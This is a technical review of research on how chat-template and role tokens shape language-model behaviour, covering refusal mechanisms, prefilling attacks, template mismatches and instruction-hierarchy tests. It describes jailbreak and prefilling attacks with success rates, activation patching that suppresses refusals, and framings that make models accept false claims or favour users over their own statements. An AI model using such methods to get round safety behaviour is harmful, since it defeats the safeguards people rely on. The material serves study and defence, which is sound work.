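Attention weights show where a head reads, but not whether the information affects the answer. To test that, Leong and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another and measures what changes. They needed a score for how inclined the model was to comply. They took its final-layer activations x at the last position, averaged them over harmless requests, and subtracted the average over harmful ones. This gives a direction d, and the score is

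m = x·d

In cross-validation, the score separated harmful from harmless requests with an average accuracy of 98.7 per cent.

Leong and colleagues then reran each harmful request, replacing value vectors at either the request's positions or the template's with those from the matching harmless request. Value vectors carry the content that an attention head passes on from a position. The researchers never patched the last position, because they read the score there. The effect is the change in m divided by the original gap between the two requests. An effect of 0 means patching did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the harmful request now scores like the harmless one.

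Patching the template positions in a few important attention heads had a large effect, while patching the request in the same heads had little. In most models, the gap stayed wide as the number of patched heads grew. The model still leaned towards refusal when harmless content replaced the whole request, as long as the template positions kept their information from the original request.

Information about the request reaches the last position both directly from the user's words and through the template, and in the experiment the route through the template mattered more. The template's positions get all of that information from the request in earlier layers, so the template does not supply the judgement.

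The score is only a proxy for behaviour, so Leong and colleagues also patched the template positions while the models wrote full replies to harmful requests, leaving the user's words unchanged. The models complied about as often as under three established jailbreaks, and sometimes more often. The difference was clearest in the Llama 3 models, which resisted the jailbreaks best. Against the 8-billion-parameter version, the three jailbreaks succeeded 0, 29.6 and 56.6 per cent of the time. Patching requires access to a model's internals, so ordinary users could not use it as an attack, but the result shows that the models' refusals depend on the template positions.

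Text-based jailbreaks seem to disturb the same positions. Leong and colleagues classified Llama 3 8B's activations at each of the five template tokens, in each layer, as harmful or harmless. When a jailbreak failed, the share classified as harmful started low but rose steeply in the middle layers, from the word "assistant" onwards, nearly reaching the level for undisguised harmful requests. When a jailbreak succeeded, the share rose only modestly, so the attack had kept evidence of harm from building up at the template tokens.

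A model can also recognize harmful text outside the template. Middle-layer classifiers built at the template positions still recognized it in the first 50 tokens of a reply. Leong and colleagues used one to monitor the reply as the model wrote it. Whenever the classifier's score crossed a threshold, they pushed the activations further in the harmful direction, which triggers a refusal. This reduced the success rate of the most effective jailbreak against Gemma 2 9B from 94.3 to 11.9 per cent, and that of the same jailbreak against Llama 3 8B from 56.6 to 16.2 per cent. They call this a proof of concept because the model's weights still contain the shortcut, and they don't claim that every safety-trained model has it.

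### Moving the assistant's header into the reply

Leong and colleagues' results leave open whether the tokens themselves matter, since any fixed string between the request and the reply might collect the same information. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment* by placing the assistant's header where a template never puts it.

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the assistant's reply and the model continues from there. Models that normally refuse nearly every request in a standard harmful set refused fewer than 10 per cent after a harmful opening of 25 tokens. With a 500-token opening, Gemma 2 9B refused between 0 and 1.3 per cent of requests across four such sets. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood longer openings than most models, but its refusal rate fell below 25 per cent at 100 tokens.

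Zhang and colleagues' remedy uses the template's assistant header to check a reply while the model is writing it. About every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation, adds the header after the unfinished reply in the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply and shows the refusal instead. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original reply continues. Without retraining, most of the well-aligned models refused more than 95 per cent of the time at every depth tested. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate also recovered to over 95 per cent, even with 500-token openings.

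For comparison, Zhang and colleagues asked each model directly whether its previous response was harmful. On Gemma 2 9B, this caught 95 to 99 per cent of the 500-token openings. The bare header, which neither asks a question nor mentions harm, did about as well as the question on most models. A version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to refuse partway through a reply reached only 47 to 61 per cent.

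The header may work simply because it ends the harmful message and starts a new reply, and the model learned to refuse at the start of replies. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a signal of harmfulness in the activations. They took 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, and sampled each reply every 25 tokens. At each point they recorded the activations at the reply's last ordinary token and at a header inserted after it, then trained a linear classifier on each set. On held-out conversations, the classifiers trained on header activations were more than 99.5 per cent accurate in every model family, while those trained on the last ordinary token were substantially less accurate.

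Part of this advantage could come from the header being the same every time. The last token of a reply can be any word, so its activations also vary for reasons unrelated to harm. But a line break is also the same every time, and in Llama 3.1 8B it gave a much weaker signal than any header token. The turn-closing marker and the word "assistant" each worked well on their own. The token's identity therefore matters as well as its position.

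The word "Assistant" often gave the clearest signal, sometimes clearer than the one from the last token of the full header. Post-training seems to have given this old word the same function as the newer markers around it, so the age of a token's embedding does not determine how much of the model's behaviour is tied to that token.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the user's request and separated only as the reply grew longer. Leong and colleagues found near-perfect separation immediately after the request. The data probably explain the difference. Leong and colleagues built their score from plain harmful requests, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a collection that includes disguised ones, whose harm may become clear only in the reply.

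A model can also encode this information without refusing. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, reinserting the header restored fewer refusals than in the other models, yet a classifier reading the same header still flagged nearly every harmful reply. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had a strong internal sense of safety despite its weaker alignment. The 20-token limit may also partly explain the smaller effect, since a model that reasons before answering may need more than 20 tokens to refuse.

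### A user header and nothing else

The header of a user's message also affects what a model writes. An application normally supplies this header together with the user's words. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 chat models a prompt that ended right after the user header, and the models wrote a plausible user request, such as a question about what materials to use for building a nest.

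Xu and colleagues repeated this until they had 4 million requests, 3 million from the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 million from the 70-billion. They needed no example questions or instructions about what to write. Sampling the 3 million requests took about an hour and a half on four graphics processors, and generating the answers took another 50 hours. More than half of the larger model's requests were for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. The method also works on chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Phi families.

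Llama 3 8B rated most of the requests as average or better in quality, but this is weak evidence because the same model had written many of them. Training a model on the requests is a better test. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on their synthetic conversations alone, and on some tasks it performed about as well as Meta's official chat model, which had supervised fine-tuning on more than 10 million examples and then preference training. The text that models generate after a user header evidently resembles real requests closely enough to be used in their place for training.

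It is less clear how the models learned to write user requests. Xu and colleagues report that the method works even on models whose developers masked the user's words out of the training loss. They suggest, but did not test, that these models keep an implicit memory of the requests they read. Pretraining on transcripts probably contributes as well, since the Llama 3 header contains the word "user". The prompt contained both that word and the markers around it, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

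In an empty context, the user header was enough to make the model write as a user, but it sometimes failed after a page of conversation written mostly by the assistant. Xu and colleagues found this when they created longer conversations by adding a new user header after a complete question and answer. The models, especially the smaller one, occasionally failed to write as the user, so Xu and colleagues added a system prompt to remind them.

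### Selecting a behaviour is different from ranking a speaker

In Poolside's Laguna models, a single template token determines whether the model answers immediately or reasons at length first. When an application turns reasoning on, the template writes an opening thinking tag just before the model's reply. When reasoning is off, the template writes only the closing tag. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, Poolside left empty reasoning blocks out of supervised fine-tuning, so the model learned to always reason after an opening tag.

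In each of these cases, the template tokens signal what kind of text should come next, whether a user's request, an assistant's reply, a refusal or a chain of reasoning. The model learns this throughout post-training, because nearly every reply token it trains on comes after the same few markers.

To follow an instruction hierarchy, a model has to connect each instruction with the header of its own message, which may be thousands of tokens back, and use that header to decide which instruction to follow. Suppose a system message tells the model to answer only in French, and a web page fetched by a tool tells it to answer in English. The header directly before the reply doesn't help the model choose, because it is the assistant's in either case. The model gets practice at this only from training examples in which instructions from different roles conflict and the right answer depends on which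 role gave each one.

A model could therefore select the right behaviour for each role token and still have no instruction hierarchy. It could write like a user after a user header, refuse dangerous requests after an assistant header, and still obey instructions in a web page. None of the experiments by Leong, Zhang or Xu and their colleagues puts two instructions in conflict or moves the same words from one role to another, so none of them measures a role label's authority. They show that role tokens strongly affect a model, which is necessary for a hierarchy but not sufficient.

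### Six kinds of template mismatch

A model that relies on its template tokens may behave differently when the template changes. The table lists six common kinds of template mismatch, what the model receives in each case, and the behaviour most at risk.

| Mismatch | What the model receives | Behaviour most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| No template | the bare question, like the first line of a document | answering instead of continuing the text, refusing, stopping |
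| Another model's template | unfamiliar markers, often split into ordinary text | telling messages apart, stopping at the end of the reply |
| Duplicated start token | two start-of-text markers in a row | quality in general, often with no visible error |
| Missing assistant opener | a conversation that ends with the user's message | starting a reply, calling a tool |
| Changed space or line break | the right markers with a different ordinary token beside them | long tasks learned through reinforcement learning |
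| Different templates in fine-tuning and use | a readable format that differs from the one in the latest training | either the new skill or the older safety behaviour |

A template can be wrong for a model even when it follows the published format. If a developer accidentally fine-tunes a model with a doubled start token, the doubled token becomes part of that model's format. Someone who later removes the extra token for deployment creates a mismatch with the format used in fine-tuning.

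### No template or the wrong one

A prompt without a template lacks the tokens where Leong and colleagues found the model's judgement about whether to refuse. The last token is instead the end of the user's text, usually a full stop or question mark. Nothing marks the end of the question, so the model may continue it.

The effect of using another model's template depends on the tokenizer. Llama 3 has no ChatML markers in its vocabulary, so its tokenizer splits them into ordinary text tokens, and the model receives these instead of role tokens. *ChatBug* (2024) found that refusals weakened when the template was absent but largely persisted after a switch to ChatML in Llama 3. One possible reason is that ChatML still puts the word "assistant" just before the reply, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment this word carried a strong signal about harm even without the markers around it. Pretraining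 may also have included enough transcripts for a model to recognize an unfamiliar chat format by its general structure.

The end of the reply is more fragile, because the application stops the model only when it detects the closing marker it expects. If the application uses ChatML and the model uses Llama 3's format, that marker may never appear. The model can then go on to write the user's next message, as it can with plain transcripts, but in this case it did produce a stop signal that the software didn't recognize.

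Base models can have the opposite problem, because the template is unfamiliar to them. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models for mathematics scored higher on bare questions than on questions wrapped in a template. The researchers suspected that the models had seen questions joined directly to answers in pretraining, which would make bare questions familiar.

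Testing a base model with an unfamiliar template can inflate estimates of how much it learns from reinforcement learning. Its starting score will understate what it can do, so some of the improvement during training will come from adapting to the template rather than getting better at mathematics. Testing the base model with several templates, and with none, gives a fairer starting point.

### A missing cue and a doubled start

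When the assistant header is missing, the prompt ends with the marker that closes the user's message. Some models recover by writing the header themselves. In an example from Xu and colleagues, Llama 3 finished a user request it had generated, wrote the closing marker and the assistant header, and then began to answer. But a model isn't trained to write the header if its developers masked it out of the training loss. It may then continue in the user's voice or produce text with no clear role.

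Tool calls are especially vulnerable because a program has to parse them. A slightly odd opening to a chat reply may pass unnoticed, but a tool call that starts in the wrong place or format fails. In 2025, the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, described such a case after investigating failed tool calls in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. One cause was that vLLM did not pass on the setting that makes the template add the assistant opener, although the published template could add it and the model's weights were fine.

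A duplicated start token also tends to come from two pieces of software that each work correctly. The template writes a start-of-text marker, and the tokenizer then adds another, as many tokenizers do by default. The model receives what looks like an empty document followed by a conversation, which should be rare in its training data. The extra token shifts everything after it by one position, but this should matter little in most current models because their attention depends on the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions. The unfamiliar pair of markers could matter more. Both tokens are valid, so the duplication should not trigger an error.

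### One space or line break

Whitespace matters because a tokenizer turns it into tokens like any other text. The two line breaks that end Llama 3's assistant header form a single token, and deleting one of them produces a different token with a different embedding. The model computes the first word of its reply at this token's position, which is also where Leong and colleagues read their compliance score.

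A trailing space in the template causes a less obvious problem. A word often has a different token ID when a space comes before it, as "assistant" does in Qwen's vocabulary. If the template already ends with a space, the model can't start its reply with the usual space-prefixed token without producing two spaces. To avoid that, it has to start with a less familiar token, which then affects the rest of the reply.

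Poolside ran into this kind of problem with its Laguna models, which work through long coding tasks with many tool calls. During reinforcement learning, the model writes part of a conversation, receives a tool result, and continues. Training software can store the model's output as text and tokenize it again before each step, but the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. The model might write "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the tokenizer would split it elsewhere. Training would then update the model using tokens it never generated. Poolside avoids this by passing token IDs directly from one step to the next, which it calls token-in, token-out.

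This solves one mismatch but can create another, because the training software now assembles conversations in its own way while the released product uses a chat template, and the two can produce different text. Poolside reports that differences as subtle as a missing newline or a trailing space can lead to "significant degradation" when a model trained by reinforcement learning goes into use, but it doesn't say how large the effect is. The claim is plausible for long coding tasks, because a template repeats its markers around every message, so one wrong newline can recur hundreds of times in a single conversation. Reinforcement learning may also make a model more sensitive to the exact format, because the model trains on only one rendering.

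To prevent this drift, Poolside added a setting that makes the production template insert the model's original output unchanged. After every step of a training conversation, the software renders the whole history through the production template with this setting on. It then checks that the result matches the training text character for character, so even one extra space makes the check fail.

Poolside says the check guarantees that the production template matches the behaviour in training, but as described it covers somewhat less. It compares text rather than token IDs, so two histories could pass even if the tokenizer splits them differently. It also inserts the assistant's messages unchanged, so it doesn't test whether the template correctly writes out a tool call that an ordinary application may have stored as separate fields. It does cover the headers, closing markers and whitespace around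 those messages, where the errors Poolside reports would usually occur.

The software that reads a model's output can cause similar failures. The Laguna template keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation. When vLLM streamed a reply, the parser Poolside started from checked whether the model had finished reasoning by searching the whole prompt for a closing thinking tag. From the second turn onwards, it could find a tag from an earlier turn and treat the new reasoning as finished. Poolside changed the parser to search only the current turn.

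The same parsers were written for streamed replies in which each piece contained exactly one token. When a piece contained several, as happens with some techniques for faster generation, the parser silently dropped any text after a boundary token. Poolside notes that the result looked identical to a model using its special tokens incorrectly. A developer who saw only the final output could easily blame the model and start retraining it, even though its tokens were correct.

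### Different templates in fine-tuning and use

Deliberately using different templates for fine-tuning and deployment helps in at least one case, although the usual advice is to use the same template everywhere. Companies often fine-tune a public chat model on their own data, which can weaken the model's refusals even when the data are harmless. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that the prompt templates used in fine-tuning and deployment strongly affect whether the refusals survive.

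They recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt (an instruction to the model to behave safely) and then including one when the model is in use. They call this "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". In experiments with school mathematics problems, medical conversations and a general instruction dataset, it greatly reduced the rise in unsafe behaviour.

A likely explanation is that fine-tuning ties new behaviour to the prompt that surrounds the examples. If the safety prompt is present during fine-tuning, the model learns to respond to it as in the new examples, which may contain no refusals. If the prompt is absent, fine-tuning is less likely to change how the model responds to it later. Africa and Holmes relied on the same effect when they tied reckless advice to a token and deleted the token before deployment.

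Whether a difference between fine-tuning and use does harm therefore depends on which behaviour the developer wants. A coding model that learned its skill in one exact format needs the same format in use. If the developer wants to preserve refusals the model learned earlier, a prompt that was absent from the latest training may work better. Lyu and colleagues use "template" in a broad sense that includes the safety prompt, and their recommended method changes this prompt. The role tokens can stay the same, so the result is evidence about the wording around a request, not about the role tokens.

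## How much changes when only the role label changes

To measure a role label's authority, researchers keep a message's words the same, move it from one role to another, and compare the model's responses. In the usual version, two messages contradict each other. The system message might ask for an answer in English and the user message for one in French, and a second prompt swaps the two requests. Let R₁ be the share of answers, across both prompts, that satisfy only the system message's request, and R₂ the share that satisfy only the user's. A model that writes English whoever asks for it will obey the system message in one prompt and the user in the other. R₁ then equals R₂, and the ratio

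R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

is 50 per cent. A higher value means that the model favours the system message, and a lower value means that it favours the user. The swap cancels out any preference for English, but it doesn't cancel out position, because the system message comes first in both prompts.

### Contradictory instructions in models from 2024

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on six models from 2024. It combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory format constraints, such as all capitals against all lower case, or at least 300 words against fewer than 50. Each combination appeared twice, with the constraints swapped between the system and user messages, which made 1,200 prompts. In one of them, the system message asks for at least 10 sentences, and the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than 5. A program can check every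 answer, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement.

Given a single constraint, the models complied 74.8 to 90.8 per cent of the time. When the system and user messages conflicted, the models followed the system message far less often, with averages from 9.6 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B to 45.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini. These averages cover short prompts, longer and more realistic ones, and three ways of dividing the prompt between the two messages. Larger models did not reliably follow the system message more often. GPT-4o averaged 40.8 per cent, below GPT-4o mini, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged 16.4 per cent, above the 8B version's 10.1 per cent.

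The table shows the percentage of the time that models obeyed the constraint that should win on the short prompts. In the last two columns, both constraints are in the user message, along with a separate instruction to follow the first one if they conflict.

| Model | One constraint, no conflict | System message against user message | Same conflict, with an added claim of priority | Priority sentence in the system message | Priority sentence in the user message |
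|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 16.9 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 20.3 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 37.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 44.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 42.2 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 36.6 | 46.9 |

Adding a claim of priority to the system message, "You must always follow this constraint", raised Llama 70B's score from 14.2 to 31.7 per cent and GPT-4o's from 47.0 to 63.8. The role label was the same with and without the sentence, so the wording alone made the difference. The gains were smaller on the longer prompts (17.8 to 25.3 for Llama 70B, 35.8 to 40.7 for GPT-4o), and Qwen's score hardly changed at either length.

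The last two columns compare results with the same priority sentence in the system role and in the user role. Five of the six models obeyed it more often in the user message, by 0.7 to 10.3 points, and GPT-4o mini obeyed it 2 points less often. Numbering the two constraints and telling the model to follow "Constraint 1" over "Constraint 2" had a much larger effect, adding 17 to 43 points in either role. Nothing in these prompts contradicts the priority sentence, so a model with a perfect instruction hierarchy should follow it in either role. The result shows only that putting the sentence in the system role did not generally make models more likely to obey it.

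The conference version, published the following year (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives the ratio R₁ / (R₁ + R₂) for three of the models as 14.4 per cent for Qwen, 23.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47.5 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Qwen and Claude therefore strongly favoured the user, while GPT-4o mini's ratio was close to that expected from a model that ignored roles and position.

The user label may not explain the lean toward the user's constraint. That constraint also came last and was in the same message as the task, and either could have favored it. GPT-4o mini's score could even reflect opposing effects from the system label and the late position of the user's constraint, which the design can't separate.

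GPT-4o did show some sign of a trained hierarchy. It mentioned that the instructions conflicted in 12 per cent of its answers, or about 144. By the published percentages, only one of those answers followed the user's constraint alone, while 69 followed the system message's and the rest followed neither. Llama 8B mentioned the conflict a little more often, but then followed the user about half the time. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. That seems likely, though GPT-4o did not mention the conflict in the other 88 per cent of its answers.

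### Bosses, journals and majorities

The 2026 version also tests whether descriptions of a source in the message text have more authority than a role label. Geng and colleagues put both constraints in one user message and attributed each to a different source. The sources were a CEO and an intern in one set of prompts, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog in another, and a majority (for example, 90 per cent of surveyed experts) and a minority in a third. They varied both the order of the constraints and which source made which request, so 50 per cent is again the neutral score.

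| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | Journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Every typed framing scored higher than the system role in the same model. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn social hierarchies from pretraining text, which is full of them, and that these hierarchies influence models more than role labels introduced in post-training do.

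The comparison is less clear-cut than it looks because the system message was disadvantaged by its position and the CEO was not. Measured against the neutral 50 per cent, Qwen barely preferred the CEO to the intern, and Claude followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO. Only the appeal to a majority had a clear effect in the expected direction in all three models. All three are also finished chat models, so showing that the preference comes from pretraining would require running the same test on base models.

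*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) casts further doubt on the social explanation. Telling a model that its partner had a PhD and 18 years of experience had a small and statistically insignificant effect on its behaviour (a 6 per cent asymmetry, p = 0.23). Stating explicitly who had authority had a larger effect. The paper concludes that models respond mainly to procedural instructions and treat credentials as information about expertise. This is more consistent with the strong effect of Geng and colleagues' plain priority sentence than with a general respect for rank.

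*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the social framings to the two Llama models. On short prompts, Llama 8B obeyed the CEO's constraint 42.1 per cent of the time and Llama 70B 42.5 per cent. The paper's figures for the system message, 6.8 and 14.2 per cent, match Geng and colleagues' to the decimal, so they aren't an independent replication.

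Zeng and colleagues also show that a model can follow a system instruction that it normally ignores. They find the attention heads through which the user's instruction contributes more than the system's to the first token of the answer. In those heads, they scale up the value vectors at the system instruction's positions and scale down those at the user's. Llama 70B's obedience to the system instruction rose from 14.2 to 83.2 per cent without retraining.

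The software has to specify which instruction should win, so this intervention doesn't test whether the model respects the label. Zeng and colleagues could also use it against the CEO, whose share fell from 42.5 to 15.9 per cent in the same model. Less targeted steering does not restore the hierarchy. *Who is In Charge?*, a follow-up to *Control Illusion*, reports that a steering vector strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to prefer, regardless of its role, and that even random directions increased compliance.

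### The same error as a thought, a message and a memory

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found that role labels had much larger effects on whether models point out errors. They had models solve arithmetic problems and logic puzzles, then inserted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, as a block of the model's own thought. They kept only the tasks on which the model continued without correcting the error.

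Next, they asked the model to audit its reasoning and to name and correct anything that looked wrong. In the baseline, they added nothing else. In the other conditions, they repeated the claim just before the audit request, identical to the byte, in one of four forms:

- a user message containing only the claim
- a user message that began with "Wait"
- a tool response from a calculator
- a system message with a pair of memory tags around the claim

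A judge model then decided whether the answer explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of them, at least one external role produced a statistically significant increase in flagged errors, and the significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the 10 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B flagged none of the errors on generated logic puzzles in the baseline, but 93.3 per cent when the claim came in a bare user message. For Claude Sonnet 4 on arithmetic, the same change raised the rate from 53.3 to 93.3 per cent. The two combinations without a significant increase had baselines of 66.7 and 76.7 per cent, which left less room for improvement.

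An added message also repeats the claim, sets it apart from the surrounding text and puts it near the end of the prompt. Chen and colleagues ran several controls for these effects, using Qwen2.5 72B on arithmetic problems.

| Presentation of the wrong claim | Flagged as wrong |
|---|---|
| once, in the model's own thought | 16.7% |
| repeated in the model's own thought | 23.3% |
| in bare brackets | 33.3% |
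| after the typed prefix "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| in XML-style tags that name no role | 40.0% |
| in a user message, with no added words | 43.3% |
| in a calculator's tool response | 43.3% |
| in a system message, with a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| in a system message, with a "note" tag | 50.0% |
| in a system message, with a "context" or "reference" tag | 53.3% |
| in a system message, with a "retrieved" tag | 63.3% |
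| in a system message, with a "memory" tag | 70.0% |

Repetition explains little of the effect. In the duplication control, a second copy of the claim inside the model's own thought, in the same late position, raised the rate by 6.7 points, which was not significant. Simple boundaries such as brackets, a prefix or empty tags raised it by 17 to 23 points. With the system memory block, the rate reached 70.0 per cent, 30 points higher than with the most effective boundary. Chen and colleagues attribute those 30 points to the role tag, and call the 46.7-point gap between the memory block and the repeated thought the pure effect of the role.

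The result with the nonsense tag contradicts that reading. When Chen and colleagues kept the claim in a system message but replaced the word "memory" with "xqzy", the rate fell to 30.0 per cent, slightly below the rate for bare brackets. Without a meaningful word in the tag, the system role had no more effect than punctuation. They accept in an appendix that the tag's wording carries "the decisive share". "Memory" is an ordinary typed word, so the memory block's 70.0 per cent is another case where text produced most of an effect usually credited to a role.

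The word might still need the system role to have this effect. Testing that would require putting a memory tag in another role, such as the model's own thought. Gemma 3 allows a similar comparison by accident, because its template has no system role and turns system messages into user messages. On that model, the memory block and the bare user message both reached 96.7 per cent, which is too close to the maximum to show whether the word adds anything.

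The results for Llama 3.3 70B are better evidence that a label can matter by itself. On arithmetic, the model flagged 60.0 per cent of the errors in a bare user message but only 3.3 per cent in a tool response. Both conditions put the same claim in a separate message at the same point in the conversation, so the message boundary and position cannot explain the gap. The only difference besides the role was the tool's name, "calculator". On the logic puzzles, the rates were 93.3 and 26.7 per cent. Qwen flagged 43.3 per cent of the arithmetic errors in both roles, so the effect of a particular label varies a great deal between models.

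Each setting has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and small differences in the table mean little. When Chen and colleagues reran the Qwen baseline for another comparison, it scored 30.0 per cent instead of 16.7, even though they had turned off random sampling. That 13.3-point difference is as large as the nonsense tag's advantage over the baseline. The 40-point gap between the memory and nonsense tags is much too large to explain this way.

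The scoring may also favour some conditions. A model can easily meet the judge's criterion for a claim in a memory block by using a phrase such as "the memory says", but it has no equally easy way to refer to a wrong step in its own thought. The judge was Qwen2.5 72B, which also wrote some of the answers. When Llama 3.3 70B judged a sample of the same answers, the two judges agreed least on those Qwen had written, at 82.5 per cent. Across all models, Qwen was the more lenient judge in 14 of the 15 disagreements.

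Chen and colleagues argue that models can check the claim in either case but haven't learned to treat part of their own reasoning as something separate that they can reject. The final answers support this. Qwen already got 76.7 per cent of the arithmetic problems right in the baseline, usually by silently recomputing the value, and 80.0 per cent with the memory block. Llama flagged far more errors with the memory block, but its accuracy was lower, at 56.7 per cent against 70.0. None of the changes in final accuracy was significant for either model. In this experiment, the label had a much clearer effect on what the models wrote about an error than on whether they solved the problem.

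Chen and colleagues also tested whether a role could make a model accept a false claim. On arithmetic problems that Qwen had previously solved, it adopted a wrong value 83.3 per cent of the time when the value appeared in its own thought, and at most 3.3 per cent of the time when it appeared in a user, tool or system message. This is a large difference in trust between the model's own words and everyone else's, but it shows no ranking of system, user and tool. The effect was also easy to override. Adoption rose from 3.3 to 70.0 per cent when the audit request included an instruction to treat the memory as truth and not verify it.

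### Trust in the user over the assistant

A label may matter more when the model can't check a claim for itself. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, tested this with facts that exist only within the conversation. The user and the assistant take turns assigning different values to the same letters, or different colours to the same objects, and the model then has to report the value or colour. Each side supplies the same amount of information, and each has the last word equally often. The bias score is

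(answers matching the user − answers matching the assistant) / (answers matching either)

It runs from −1, when the model always sides with its own earlier statements, to 1, when it always sides with the user.

Pan and colleagues tested 52 models on almost 3,000 conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored close to 0.8, meaning about 90 per cent of their usable answers matched the user. Most Claude 3 models also favoured the user. GPT-5, the Claude 4 models, and the models from DeepSeek, Google and xAI had little or no bias. Across developers, models trained to reason before answering were close to neutral.

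A model can get a neutral score of zero without weighing the two sources carefully. It could always repeat the latest assignment, for example, because the dataset balances the order. A high score isn't necessarily a fault either. If a user says that x is 5 after the assistant has said it is 7, the user may be correcting the assistant, and a helpful model should usually accept that.

The base models showed no consistent bias, while the instruction-tuned versions of the same families clearly favoured the user. To find out which part of post-training caused this, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in several ways. Training on human preferences between answers increased the bias in both models, and supervised training on worked reasoning reduced it. A few hundred steps of preference training on the made-up assignments could either increase or reduce the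 bias.

That training also changed which side the models took in debates on philosophical questions, which looked nothing like the training data. The published version, by Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), also reports the same result for debates on factual and policy questions. The user label's authority in these models therefore comes mostly from post-training, and a modest amount of further training can reverse it.

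The apparent conflict between Pan's results and Chen's probably comes from what the model could verify. Models trusted the user more in one experiment and rejected the user's claim more often in the other. A model can't check an arbitrary colour, so it has to choose which source to believe. It can calculate 5 × 16, and a user's message seems to prompt it to comment on the error instead of silently passing over it. No experiment has varied only how easy the claim is to check, so this explanation is a guess.

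### Scores after training on conflicts

These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Even Zeng and colleagues' July 2026 paper used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The low scores in *Control Illusion* are therefore weak evidence about current frontier models, whose developers have had time to train against this kind of failure. A higher score in a newer model could reflect training on similar conflicts as well as the authority the model gives the label.

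Zeng and colleagues list three efforts from 2026 alone, IH-Challenge, VerIH and HieraSuite, that train models to resolve contradictions between system and user messages. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with VerIH improved results in conflict tests by about 20 percentage points. The same training also reduced the success rate of jailbreaks and prompt injections by up to 20 points, although the training data did not cover those attacks.

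Transfer to new kinds of conflict is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the model is using the role label. Suppose a model has been trained on thousands of prompts where a format rule in the system message should override one in the user message. It could score well on a similar test by reading the role, or by learning that the earlier of two format rules takes priority. Both strategies give the same answers when the system message comes first. A test of the label would have to change the role while keeping the words and their order fixed, and use conflicts that weren't in the training data.

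Geng and colleagues tried part of this in the 2025 version of *Control Illusion*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to put the system message first in four of their six types of conflict and tested it on the other two, rotating the types so that each served as a test. Transfer should have been easy, because training and testing used the same writing tasks and equally simple constraints, but the gains were inconsistent across conflict types. Only about 3,000 of the 23,000 training examples involved conflicts, so a developer with far more data might do better.

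## Why fine-tuned models learn position and task type instead of the role tag

In ordinary chat data, the system message comes first, user messages read like requests, and assistant messages read like answers. The role tag, the header that names the role, therefore adds little information for predicting the assistant's reply. This can lead to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that correlated with the right answer in training and fails when that correlation no longer holds.

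### A toy classifier with two cues

As an illustration, take a linear classifier that must decide whether a message comes from the system (+1) or the user (−1). It sees a style feature, which is +3 for text that reads like a system message and −3 for text that reads like a user's, and a tag feature, which is +1 or −1. In the training data, the two always agree. The score is

score = a × style + b × tag

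Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent reduces the squared difference between the score and the correct label.

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so a, the weight on style, grows three times as fast as b, the weight on the tag. Training ends when 3a + b = 1, which gives a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Because a feature's size affects both its learned weight and the input which that weight multiplies, style contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the score and the tag contributes only 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1.

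Suppose a user writes something that reads like a system message. The score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the classifier labels it "system". More data of the same kind won't help, because the error on the training examples is already zero.

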